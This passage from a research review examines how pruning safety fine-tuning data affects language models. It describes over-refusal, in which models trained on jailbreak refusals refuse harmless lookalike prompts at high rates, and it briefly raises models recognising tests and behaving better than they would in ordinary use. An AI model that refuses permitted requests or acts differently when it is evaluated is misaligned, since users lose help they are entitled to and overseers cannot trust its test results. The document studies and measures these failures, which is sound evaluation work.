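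The harmless lookalikes also changed how the model responded to attacks. Most of the training responses to these prompts answer the legitimate part of the question, decline any risky part and end with a sentence expressing hope that this helps. The model ended 20% of its safe answers to S-Eval's jailbreaks with that sentence after training on both lookalikes and harmful prompts, but never did so after training on harmful prompts alone. It had applied a way of responding to harmless questions to disguised harmful ones.

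### How long refusal lasts

Developers who prune safety data usually test the model before releasing it, but customers often fine-tune it again on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of safety examples affects how well refusals survive this further training. They used base models so that hidden safety training would not affect the results. They trained the models on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with up to 7,774 harmful prompts and refusals, then fine-tuned them a second time.

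The table shows how often, in percent, two Llama 2 models gave harmful responses to plain harmful requests before and after the second round on SAMSum, a harmless dataset of chat conversations and their summaries. The subsets here are random.

| Safety examples | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3 | 55.7 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 | 48.7 | 28.7 | 80.0 |
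| 5,000 | 6.7 | 36.7 | 11.3 | 76.3 |
| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 9.0 | 53.3 |

Discarding about a third of the safety examples lowered the 13B model's score by 2 points in the first test and by 23 points after further fine-tuning. Examples that looked redundant in the first test mattered after the fine-tuning. Each setting was run only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the gap also widened for the 7B model after further fine-tuning.

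However, safety training on more examples sometimes held up worse under later fine-tuning. On Gemma 2 9B, training on random subsets of 1,000 examples held up better than training on random subsets of 5,000 in three of the four fine-tuning tasks. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, the model trained on 1,000 safety examples gave harmful responses 53% of the time, compared with 90% for the model trained on all 7,774. The paper does not explain this result.

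Hsiung and colleagues were mainly interested in which examples last. They ranked each safety example $a$ by its average cosine similarity to the later fine-tuning data $T$:

$$\text{sim}(a)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{b\in T}\frac{f(a)\cdot f(b)}{\lVert f(a)\rVert\,\lVert f(b)\rVert}$$

Here $f$ is the model's internal state at the last token of an example. They then built subsets of 1,000 and 5,000 examples by taking the most similar examples, the least similar or a random selection. Across four models, four tasks and two subset sizes, the least similar subset left the model safer than the most similar one in 31 of 32 comparisons, by about 6 points on average. The abstract reports a largest gap of 10.33 points, but the paper's tables contain larger ones, up to 20 points on Gemma 2 2B after fine-tuning on SAMSum.

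On Llama 2 7B, the three kinds of subset were almost equally safe before the second round, so a test at that point would have shown almost no difference between them. On the 13B model, the most similar subsets were already up to 6 points worse, so part of the later gap on that model did not come from differences in durability.

The proposed explanation is that safety training on a narrow range of examples breaks down when later training covers the same range. This kind of variety differs from the number of topics or attacks in a subset because it depends on the later training data, which the developer may never see. The explanation is most useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and can compare their data with several safety sets in advance. Such a company can also add safety examples to the later training. On the 7B model, adding safety examples equal to 3% of the SAMSum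 data reduced harmful responses from 48.7% to 6.3% for the model with 1,000 original safety examples and from 29.7% to 2.7% for the model with all of them. This removes most of the damage from pruning, if the developer controls the later training.

### What would reconcile the results

Egida's result fits with the others if variety matters most for attacks that a model can't yet handle. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' models already had substantial safety training, so they mostly needed reinforcement, and how much they got depended on the number of pairs. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B also had earlier training but initially failed on most of the chosen attacks, and leaving an attack out of their data hurt their results considerably. Li and colleagues' Llama model had no safety training, and careful coverage cut its jailbreak failures by a fifth to a half.

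The answer also depends on what researchers count as variety. Refusal seems to carry over easily between topics, so training on six topics instead of one should have little effect. It carries over less reliably between ways of disguising a request, and a model can't learn from refusals alone to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Within each kind of example, adding more helps until the model has learned the pattern. Li and colleagues saw the gains flatten at around 1,000 examples when the test prompts came from the same pool as the training data, where gains would be expected to flatten first.

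If this account is right, Egida's variety experiment should come out differently on a model without earlier safety training. With the number of pairs fixed at 2,000, going from one attack style to twelve should clearly lower the success rate of unfamiliar attacks. If it didn't, the losses in the ReSA and mixture-of-experts experiments would need another explanation, such as the researchers' choice of which attacks to leave out.

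## What pruning does to harmless requests that look harmful

A low attack success rate doesn't show whether a dataset has taught a model to recognise harm or only to refuse anything unusual.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on refusals of requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda. The average unsafe rate on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that they can't separate transfer to other kinds of harm from this increase in refusals of safe requests.

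Careful selection doesn't prevent over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' rule of keeping the easiest preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 30,000 pairs selected by that rule had an attack success rate of 0.0% on WildJailbreak, but it also refused 39% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. On two smaller models, Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest instead, and the rate with Selective DPO was within 2 points of the rate with all 259,000 pairs. XSTest consists of prompts with alarming words, so it may not measure how models respond to harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks.

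### How a model learns the form instead of the intent

Suppose prompts differ only in intent, which is harmful or harmless, and in form, which is plain or jailbreak-like (a long role-play, for example). The table shows what three simple rules do with each combination.

| Prompt | Refuse if the intent is harmful | Refuse if the form is jailbreak-like | Refuse if either is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
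| Plain and harmless | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Plain and harmful | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Jailbreak | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless lookalike | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |

All three rules stop every jailbreak and fit a training set in which ordinary requests are answered and jailbreaks are refused. Adding plain harmful prompts eliminates the second rule, but only harmless requests that look harmful can eliminate the third. If pruning removes those requests, the remaining data doesn't favour the correct rule over the third, however many harmful examples are left.

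What the model learns then depends on which feature is easier to detect. Let $h$ be 1 for harmful intent and $f$ be 1 for jailbreak-like form, and otherwise 0. A very simple model refuses with probability

$$P(\text{refuse})=\sigma(a\,h+b\,k\,f-c)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are weights that start at zero, $c$ sets the threshold, and $k$ is how much more strongly form registers than intent. If the training set contains only ordinary requests and jailbreaks, $h$ and $f$ are always equal. Each training step then changes $b$ by $k$ times as much as $a$, so $b=ka$ throughout. A jailbreak's score before subtracting $c$ is $a+k^2a$, and form contributes $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of that, or 80% when $k=2$. If $c$ is half the jailbreak's score, the model refuses every lookalike and answers every plain harmful prompt.

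Real models are far more complicated, but researchers have found both errors in models trained against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent reads. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that such models missed attacks that lacked familiar trigger words and refused harmless text that contained them. One defence wrongly rejected about 70% of harmless inputs with trigger words, whatever the context. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) explains the false alarms much as the table does. Without harmless examples that resemble attacks, training never penalises a model for refusing such requests.

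Models can also learn to refuse the harmless content of harmful requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 4% of these rewritten prompts. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Giving harmless examples 80% of the weight in the loss reduced the refusal rate only to 71%.

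### Hard prompts with and without lookalikes

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, provide the most direct test of how selection affects both errors. They sampled 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and generated 64 responses to each with the model they were about to train. Three automatic judges labelled every response. The difficulty score of a prompt $p$ is its harmful rate:

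$$\operatorname{hr}(p)=\frac{\text{number of responses that at least two judges call harmful}}{64}$$

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, 2,388 prompts were eligible because they sometimes got a harmful response and sometimes a safe one. Another 2,607 never got a harmful response, so there was nothing to correct, and 5 always did, so there was no safe response to train on. For each eligible prompt, Gupta and colleagues picked one of the model's own safe responses at random as the training target.

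They then trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of the pool and another on a random half as a control. The cutoff for the hardest half was a harmful rate of about 9%. Most prompts below it were very easy, and 76% had drawn at most 3 harmful responses out of 64. They trained two more copies on the same halves, alternating one to one with lookalikes, which were harmless WildJailbreak prompts written like jailbreaks, again with the model's own answers. They trained a further copy only on ordinary harmless prompts. The paper reports no model trained on the whole pool, so it compares ways of selecting a subset but doesn't measure what is lost by training on a subset instead of the whole pool.

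The first three columns give attack success rates and the last three give refusal rates on harmless prompts, all in per cent. WildGuardMix is a second collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and ClearHarm contains clearly harmful requests.

| Training data, 8B model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | ClearHarm | WildJailbreak lookalikes | WildGuardMix lookalikes | Plain harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
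| None | 11.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

Without lookalikes in the training data, training on either half stopped most of the attacks, but the models refused about four in five harmless lookalikes and a third of plain harmless requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts increased refusals much less, so most of the increase came from the jailbreak examples. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports a similar result for Llama 2 when harmful jailbreaks were the only safety data in its fine-tuning mix.

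Mixing in lookalikes undid much of this damage but let some attacks through again. Gupta and colleagues write that attack success was still well below the original model's on all three safety tests, but that isn't true of WildGuardMix on the 8B model, where the rate was 3.2% before training and 2.9% or 4.4% after it. With the random half, the model did worse on both WildGuardMix's jailbreaks and its lookalikes than before training.

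They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had 2,488 eligible prompts.

| Training data, 3B model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | ClearHarm | WildJailbreak lookalikes | WildGuardMix lookalikes | Plain harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 21.8 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 11.8 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 28.1 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 55.1 |
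| Random half | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 19.0 |
| Random half and lookalikes | 6.8 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 13.7 |

The smaller model refused more lookalikes than the 8B model after every kind of training that included jailbreaks. Attack success against it on WildJailbreak also fell by 8 points after training on ordinary harmless prompts, so the jailbreak examples may not fully explain the larger drops.

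Without lookalikes, the choice of which half to train on hardly affected attack success. With lookalikes, training on the hardest half lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 points on the 3B model, but raised refusal of the matching lookalikes by 19 and 14 points, respectively. The WildGuardMix results show the same pattern.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier prompts in the random half teach finer distinctions. A related explanation comes from the two-feature model. A jailbreak that often succeeds probably hides its intent well, so the model relies more on form. If intent registers half as strongly, $k$ rises from 2 to 4 and form's share of the score rises from 80% to 94%. Training order might also matter, because the prompts in the hardest half ran from hardest to easiest, while those in the random half were in random order.

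### Weighing the two errors

A model can stop more attacks because it distinguishes jailbreaks from lookalikes better, or because it has become readier to refuse both. Signal detection theory has a standard measure for the first:

$$d'=z(1-a)-z(r)$$

Here $a$ is the attack success rate and $r$ is the share of lookalikes refused. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx1$. If a model refuses more requests of every kind, both terms rise and $d'$ stays roughly the same.

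On WildJailbreak, the original 8B model has a $d'$ of 2.0. Training on either half without lookalikes lowers it to about 1.1. With lookalikes, it is 1.7 for the hardest half and 1.9 for the random half. The original 3B model has a $d'$ of 1.9, and training on either half lowers it to 1.0 without lookalikes and 1.4 with them. By this measure, no model trained on jailbreaks distinguished the two kinds of prompt better than the model it started from. The measure is rough here because a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. But it suggests that models trained on the hardest half did better on attacks because they refused more, and that the 8B model was also somewhat worse at telling the prompts apart.

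Refusing more may still be worth it if harmful responses are costly enough. Let a harmful response cost $\lambda$ times as much as a refused lookalike, and let a service receive $N$ lookalikes for every jailbreak. With both rates in per cent, the cost per 100 jailbreaks is

$$\text{cost}=\lambda a+Nr$$

The table uses the WildJailbreak results with $N=1$.

| Training data | 8B, λ = 2 | 8B, λ = 10 | 3B, λ = 2 | 3B, λ = 10 |
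| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.4 | 137.4 | 54.5 | 215.3 |
| Hardest half | 88.0 | 104.8 | 92.2 | 101.0 |
| Random half | 84.8 | 109.6 | 93.2 | 100.4 |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 59.2 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 100.2 |
| Random half and lookalikes | 45.8 | 109.0 | 66.0 | 120.4 |

If a harmful response is twice as bad as a wrong refusal, the random half with lookalikes is better than the hardest half with lookalikes, though leaving the model alone is at least as good. If a harmful response is ten times as bad, the hardest half with lookalikes is the best option on both models, but on the 3B model it barely beats training that makes the model refuse nine in ten lookalikes. The ranking of the two mixed sets changes at $\lambda=6.8$ on the 8B model and $\lambda=4.1$ on the 3B model.

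These thresholds grow in proportion to $N$. A service that gets ten lookalikes for every jailbreak should prefer the hardest half only if a harmful response is at least 68 times as bad as refusing a harmless request on the 8B model, or 41 times on the 3B model. A developer might consider help with a biological weapon that much worse, but is unlikely to think the same of an insulting joke.

Most services also receive many plain harmless requests. With lookalikes in the mix, training on the hardest half rather than the random half lowered the refusal rate on plain requests by 2.4 points for the 8B model but raised it by 5.3 points for the 3B model. If plain requests greatly outnumber lookalikes, this effect could determine which half is better to use. With only one training run per setting, the effect is too uncertain to justify a general preference for the hardest half.

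### Pruning the harmless examples

Researchers who prune safety data to limit its side effects usually cut the harmful examples. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), for instance, uses about 13,000 selected safety examples instead of 60,000 to protect helpfulness. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data in a fine-tuning mix and found that lower attack success generally came with higher over-refusal. Few researchers have cut the harmless examples and measured both attack success and over-refusal.

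Li and colleagues come closest to testing this. While looking for the best mix for their dataset, they kept 1,200 harmful examples and varied the number of lookalikes, which are harmless requests that look harmful. The Llama model refused 1.4% of harmless validation prompts with 1,200 lookalikes, 4.0% with 600, and 12.0% with none. Halving the lookalikes did not improve safety, and the unsafe rate rose from 1.10% to 1.45%.

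The lookalikes in the validation set came from the same source and generator as those in the training set. On five outside benchmarks, the model trained on the finished dataset refused between 11% and 52% of harmless requests, though Li and colleagues used a higher learning rate for that run. The lowest rate was on *FalseReject* (2025), a collection of 16,000 harmless prompts that appear harmful, which had also inspired Li and colleagues' method for writing lookalikes. Tests that resemble the training data can evidently overstate how well a model handles harmless requests, as they can with attacks.

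They also compared full datasets with subsets pruned at random to 2,400 examples, which keep harmful and harmless examples in roughly their original proportions. The table gives the average refusal rate on the five benchmarks of harmless requests, first for the full dataset and then for the subset.

| Dataset | Harmless examples | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak | About half | 28.5 → 36.8 | 28.5 → 33.2 |
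| TRIDENT-Edge | None | 49.2 → 52.1 | 40.4 → 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Core | None | 50.7 → 47.8 | 37.4 → 35.3 |

Pruning WildJailbreak raised over-refusal on both models, while pruning the datasets without harmless examples lowered it in three of four cases. This fits the idea that models need fewer examples to learn to refuse indiscriminately than to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, keeping the ratio of harmful to harmless examples constant during pruning is not enough to keep over-refusal from rising.

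Well-chosen harmless examples can make up for a large cut in data. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca with 248 harmless ones built from the harmful training prompts. Refusals on a hard set of harmless requests that look harmful fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, while attack success on Sorry-bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The model trained with Alpaca was a poor baseline, since it refused 96% of school mathematics problems. With reinforcement learning, which avoided that problem, refusals on the hard set still fell from 98.5% to 57.1%, but attack success rose more, from 8.2% to 25.3%.

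These examples seem to be effective because they are close to the harmful prompts. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites that could drop a detail of the original request, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55% and attack success fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) uses the same idea to select training examples, applying DPO to harmless prompts whose internal representations are close to those of harmful ones.

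López-Ávila and colleagues paired harmless requests that look harmful with harmful requests on the same political topics. On 1,539 held-out pairs, adding this data to training cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2% and refusals of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. If both kinds of request are equally common, this is an improvement unless answering a harmful request is at least about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The training sets were not perfectly matched in other respects, so the pairs may not account for the whole change.

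Over-refusal depends on the responses in the training data as well as the prompts. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to harmless prompts with verified answers from the model being trained, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on reasons for declining, without an explicit refusal statement, refused fewer harmless requests at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. A selection rule based only on prompts would miss both effects.

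Some pipelines also prune by accident. In López-Ávila and colleagues' data, 20% of the harmful prompts produced no acceptable refusal on the first attempt, and a standard pipeline would drop them. Restoring them with stock refusals raised over-refusal from 15.2% to 25.2% when the answers to harmless prompts came from another model, but made almost no difference (5.2% and 4.4%) when those answers came from the model itself. Including these hard prompts therefore need not increase over-refusal if the harmless part of the data is good enough.

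Harmless examples may also need to cover each kind of output the model produces. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, trained a model that can answer questions about an image or mark a location in it. Dropping all the safety data in question-and-answer form raised refusals of harmless questions on an outside benchmark from 24.7% to 55.0%. The dropped data contained refusals as well as harmless examples, yet the model refused harmful questions slightly more often on all three safety tests.

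## What a fair test of pruning must hold fixed

Comparing a model trained on a pruned dataset with one trained on the full dataset measures the effect of pruning only if the models differ in nothing else. Few published comparisons meet that standard, often because the researchers were studying a different question. Most of the problems can be fixed with fairly little work.

### Training length and the starting model

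Researchers often train on every dataset for the same number of epochs, or passes over the data, so a small dataset produces far fewer updates to the model's weights than a large one. Li and colleagues trained for two epochs with 32 examples per update, which comes to 150 updates for 2,400 examples and about 16,400 for all of WildJailbreak. If a model trained on the pruned data does worse, the pruning may have removed important examples, or the model may have had too few updates.

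Adding epochs, as Cao and colleagues did for their small ReSA subsets, makes the model see each example more often. After 15 passes, a model may memorize the exact wording of 500 examples, which could help it on familiar prompts and hurt it on unfamiliar ones. It therefore makes sense to run one schedule with equal epochs and another with equal updates. A drop in performance that appears under both probably comes from the missing examples. Comparing two subsets of the same size avoids this problem, because both get the same number of updates under either schedule.

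The choice of starting model can also make it hard to tell what a subset taught. Cao and colleagues tested subset sizes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already aligned. Before any ReSA training, HarmBench's classifier rated 97.1% of the model's responses to plain harmful requests as safe, and training on the full dataset raised this to 98.4%. On these requests, a subset that taught the model nothing would have scored only 1.3 points below the full dataset.

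Researchers can avoid most of this problem by starting from a base model trained only to follow general instructions, as Li and colleagues did with Llama. They should still report the starting model's score and train another copy on ordinary examples alone, because fine-tuning has effects of its own. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning on general instructions with no safety content made two small models substantially more harmful.

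### Selection, size and the choice of test

Let $u_R$ be the unsafe rate of a model trained on a random subset of the same size as the selected one. The loss from pruning then splits into two parts:

$$u_S-u_D=(u_R-u_D)+(u_S-u_R)$$

Comparing the full-data model with one trained on a random subset of the same size as the selected subset measures the effect of size. Comparing the random subset with the selected one measures the effect of selection. Suppose the full-data model fails on 2% of jailbreaks and the model trained on the selected subset fails on 6%. If the model trained on the random subset fails on 12%, the selection rule prevented most of the damage, but if it fails on 4%, the rule made things worse. STAR-1 and Cliff-as-a-Judge have no random-subset control, so their selection rules could have either helped or hurt.

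*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many proposed selection methods do worse than random selection when they pick large subsets from large pools. *H-MSAE* (2026) is a better-designed study. It compares 50,000 selected instruction examples with both a random 50,000 and the full dataset, at three model sizes, and also includes experiments with three training seeds.

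Tuning on the test benchmarks causes a different problem. Li and colleagues compared five selection rules, using training settings they chose by searching 108 combinations of learning rate, epochs and batch size. They scored the combinations on SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, two of the benchmarks they later used to compare the rules. All five rules used the same settings, so the search doesn't obviously favour one of them.

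Searching over configurations, however, inflates the winning score. If 108 equally good configurations each had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would look about 2.5 points better than it was. Gao and colleagues set Selective DPO's cutoff using their main benchmark's prompts, which raises the same concern. A separate validation set avoids this, as long as researchers use the test set only once, at the end.

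If the test comes from the same source as the training pool, the distribution shift largely disappears. Careful selection also loses much of its benefit, because a random subset already resembles the test. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), selection improved only slightly on random sampling when the pool and the target data came from the same dataset. Such a test is therefore biased towards finding that neither pruning nor selection matters much. To prevent this, whole topics and attack styles can be set aside for testing before selection begins, as in Egida.

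### How many prompts a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for comparing two models. If a model fails on a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of that share, and of the difference between two models, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}$$

Suppose the full-data model fails on 5 of 250 jailbreaks (2%) and the pruned model fails on 15 (6%). The standard errors are 0.89 and 1.50 percentage points, so the 4-point difference has a standard error of 1.74 points. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.4 points, so pruning might have raised the failure rate by a negligible amount or more than quadrupled it.

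Researchers can work out in advance how many prompts they need. To detect a difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each model must answer about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates this kind of calculation.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
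| --- | --- |
| 2% and 6% | 370 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 |

Test sets are often smallest where the distribution shift is greatest. In *ReSI*, Zheng and colleagues used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which they class as in-distribution, but only 159 for an adaptive attack and 50 for another difficult attack. With 50 prompts, one response changes the rate by 2 percentage points.

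The excess adversarial loss $E$ is even harder to measure because it combines the errors of four rates. Suppose pruning raises failures from 2% to 6% on jailbreaks and from 1% to 2% on plain prompts, with 250 prompts of each kind. $E$ is then 3 points, with an interval from −1 to 7. The study would detect the loss on jailbreaks but couldn't show that it was larger than the loss on plain prompts. Showing that difference would take about 920 prompts of each kind.

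Studies with many benchmarks also produce false positives. If pruning had no effect, 12 independent comparisons would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. *evalci* can correct for this across every comparison in a study, including those that might otherwise go unreported.

### Paired prompts and repeated training

The calculations above treat the two models' results as independent, but the models normally answer the same prompts. Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the pruned model fails, and $c$ the number on which only the full-data model fails. The difference is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

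$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example with 5 and 15 failures, suppose the pruned model also fails on all 5 prompts that the full-data model fails on. Then $b=10$ and $c=0$, and the interval narrows to 1.6–6.4 points. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, $b=15$ and $c=5$, and the interval is slightly wider than before. A table of percentages can't show which of these happened, so researchers should publish the result for each prompt. In practice, pairing will probably narrow the interval a good deal, because similar models tend to fail on the same jailbreaks.

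Prompts built from the same request are not independent. Egida's test set applies nine attack templates to each request. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.3, 900 prompts built from 100 requests give about as much precision as 265 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for such clusters made the standard error up to three times as large on real benchmarks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases to account for this.

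Responses to the same prompt also vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, so it is better to sample several responses per prompt and average the results.

Testing on more prompts and responses doesn't measure how much a result depends on a single training run. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests across five runs, though some of this spread came from randomness in the responses. The fine-tuning was making these models less safe, and results may vary less when training makes models safer. But a 9-point range is larger than many of the differences between selection rules.

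If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 4.2 points from this variation alone. Averaging five runs of each reduces it to 1.9 points. Each run on a random subset should also draw a new subset, since one draw may include a rare type of attack that another misses.

### What automatic judges do to small differences

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked Egida's judge, Llama Guard, on 1,000 responses, each labelled by three of five human raters. The judge's labels matched the raters' 77.67% of the time, excluding responses the raters marked as uncertain. Agreement with individual raters ranged from 74.22% to 81.00%. The raters agreed with each other only 75.48% of the time, so some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as unsafe.

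A judge that disagrees with people on 22% of responses can still detect a 4-point difference, but only if it makes the same kinds of error on both models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why. If the true failure rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$m=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 10% of safe ones (its false positive rate, or FPR), true failure rates of 2% and 6% become measured rates of 11.6% and 14.8%. The difference shrinks only from 4 percentage points to 3.2, but the ratio falls from 3 to 1.3, so a threefold increase in failures would look modest.

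If both models truly fail on 2% of prompts, but the judge's false positive rate is 10% for one and 14% for the other, their measured failure rates are 11.6% and 15.5%. The difference of about 4 points comes entirely from the judge's errors. This can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each system's responses, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

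Pruning changes how a model words its refusals and partial answers, which could easily change how accurately a judge scores them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that the judges' accuracy depends on both the model and the attack, and is often close to chance. Those figures overstate the problem for a typical test, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. Even so, the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of data. For one ReSA-trained model under one attack, the unsafe rate was 30% with Llama Guard and 10% with HarmBench's classifier.

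When failures are rare, people can check every flagged response, or a few dozen per model in the example with 250 prompts. They should also label a random sample of the responses that the judge passed, without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers can then estimate error rates separately for each model and type of attack, and solve the equation above for $\alpha$.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

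A fixed attack set contains prompts written in advance, often against a different model. An adaptive attacker sees the target's responses and revises the prompt. Cao and colleagues tested both forms of one attack on a Llama model trained on the full ReSA dataset. As scored by Llama Guard, the model failed on 10% of prompts developed against GPT-4o-mini and 30% of those developed against the model itself. They used only fixed prompts to test models trained on small subsets.

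If pruning leaves a narrow gap in a model's defences, a fixed set of test prompts may include only a few that expose it, whereas an adaptive attacker can search for it. Attacks developed against the full-data model and reused on the pruned one would also miss gaps that only the pruned model has, so the attacker should develop new attacks for each model.

Both models must face the same number of attempts and the same rule for counting success. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison that scored one response per request for one attack and 392 for another, since at least one success is much more likely in 392 responses. More attempts also give the judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after correction for these false alarms.

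### Uneven results and recognised tests

An average over a benchmark can hide a failure in one part of it. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly models performed across the parts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Where performance was uneven, removing some questions of overrepresented types substantially changed the models' average scores. These benchmarks tested ability rather than safety, but the same could happen with a jailbreak benchmark dominated by one kind of attack.

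Breaking the results down by attack and topic helps only if each group is large enough. Sorry-bench has 10 basic prompts in each of its 44 categories. A model that passes all 10 could still have a true failure rate of up to 26% in that category, at 95% confidence. With 100 prompts and no failures, that upper limit is 3%.

A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The experimental sections of Egida, ReSA, and the paper by Li and colleagues describe no control for this. Test recognition would bias a comparison if training on the full data made a model better at spotting benchmark prompts, which seems possible when the training data and the benchmark share a style. Researchers could rewrite some test prompts to look like ordinary user messages with the same underlying requests, then check whether the gap between the pruned and full-data models changes.

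### An experiment that would separate the positions

A fair test could start with one pool of 40,000 examples, labelled by topic, attack family and intent. A quarter of the examples would be harmless lookalikes. Before pruning, the researchers would hold out several topics and attack families for the final test, and others for tuning. They would also make five attack families rare, with 40 examples each. A random 5% of the pool would contain about two examples from each rare family, and would have about a 13% chance of missing any given family entirely.

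The researchers would start with two base models of about 8 billion parameters and no safety training. They would keep 50%, 20% or 5% of the pool, using five selection rules: random, highest quality, easiest, hardest and widest coverage. Every model would get 1,250 updates of 32 examples, which is one pass over the full pool or 20 passes over the smallest subsets. A few extra runs that make only one pass over random subsets would show how much the repetition matters.

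With five seeds per setting, this requires 80 main runs for each base model. At the speed Li and colleagues report, each run would take about 8 GPU-hours, so the total across base models is around 1,300 GPU-hours, not counting selection and testing. A university group could easily manage that.

Each test set would have at least 1,200 independent requests, enough to distinguish failure rates of 2% and 4%. The same requests would appear in plain and disguised form so that researchers could calculate $E$ from paired results. An adaptive attacker would get the same number of attempts against every model. The researchers would decide in advance how large a difference in failure rate still counts as equally safe, say 2 percentage points, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that two models are equally safe. Every row of the table except the last gives the predictions for a random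 5% subset compared with the full pool.

| Measurement | If a small set is enough | If pruning removes protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures on plain harmful prompts | Rise by less than 2 points | Rise by less than 2 points |
| Failures on rare attack families | Rise by less than 2 points | Multiply, especially where the subset has no example |
| Failures on held-out attack families | Rise by less than 2 points | Rise clearly more than on plain prompts |
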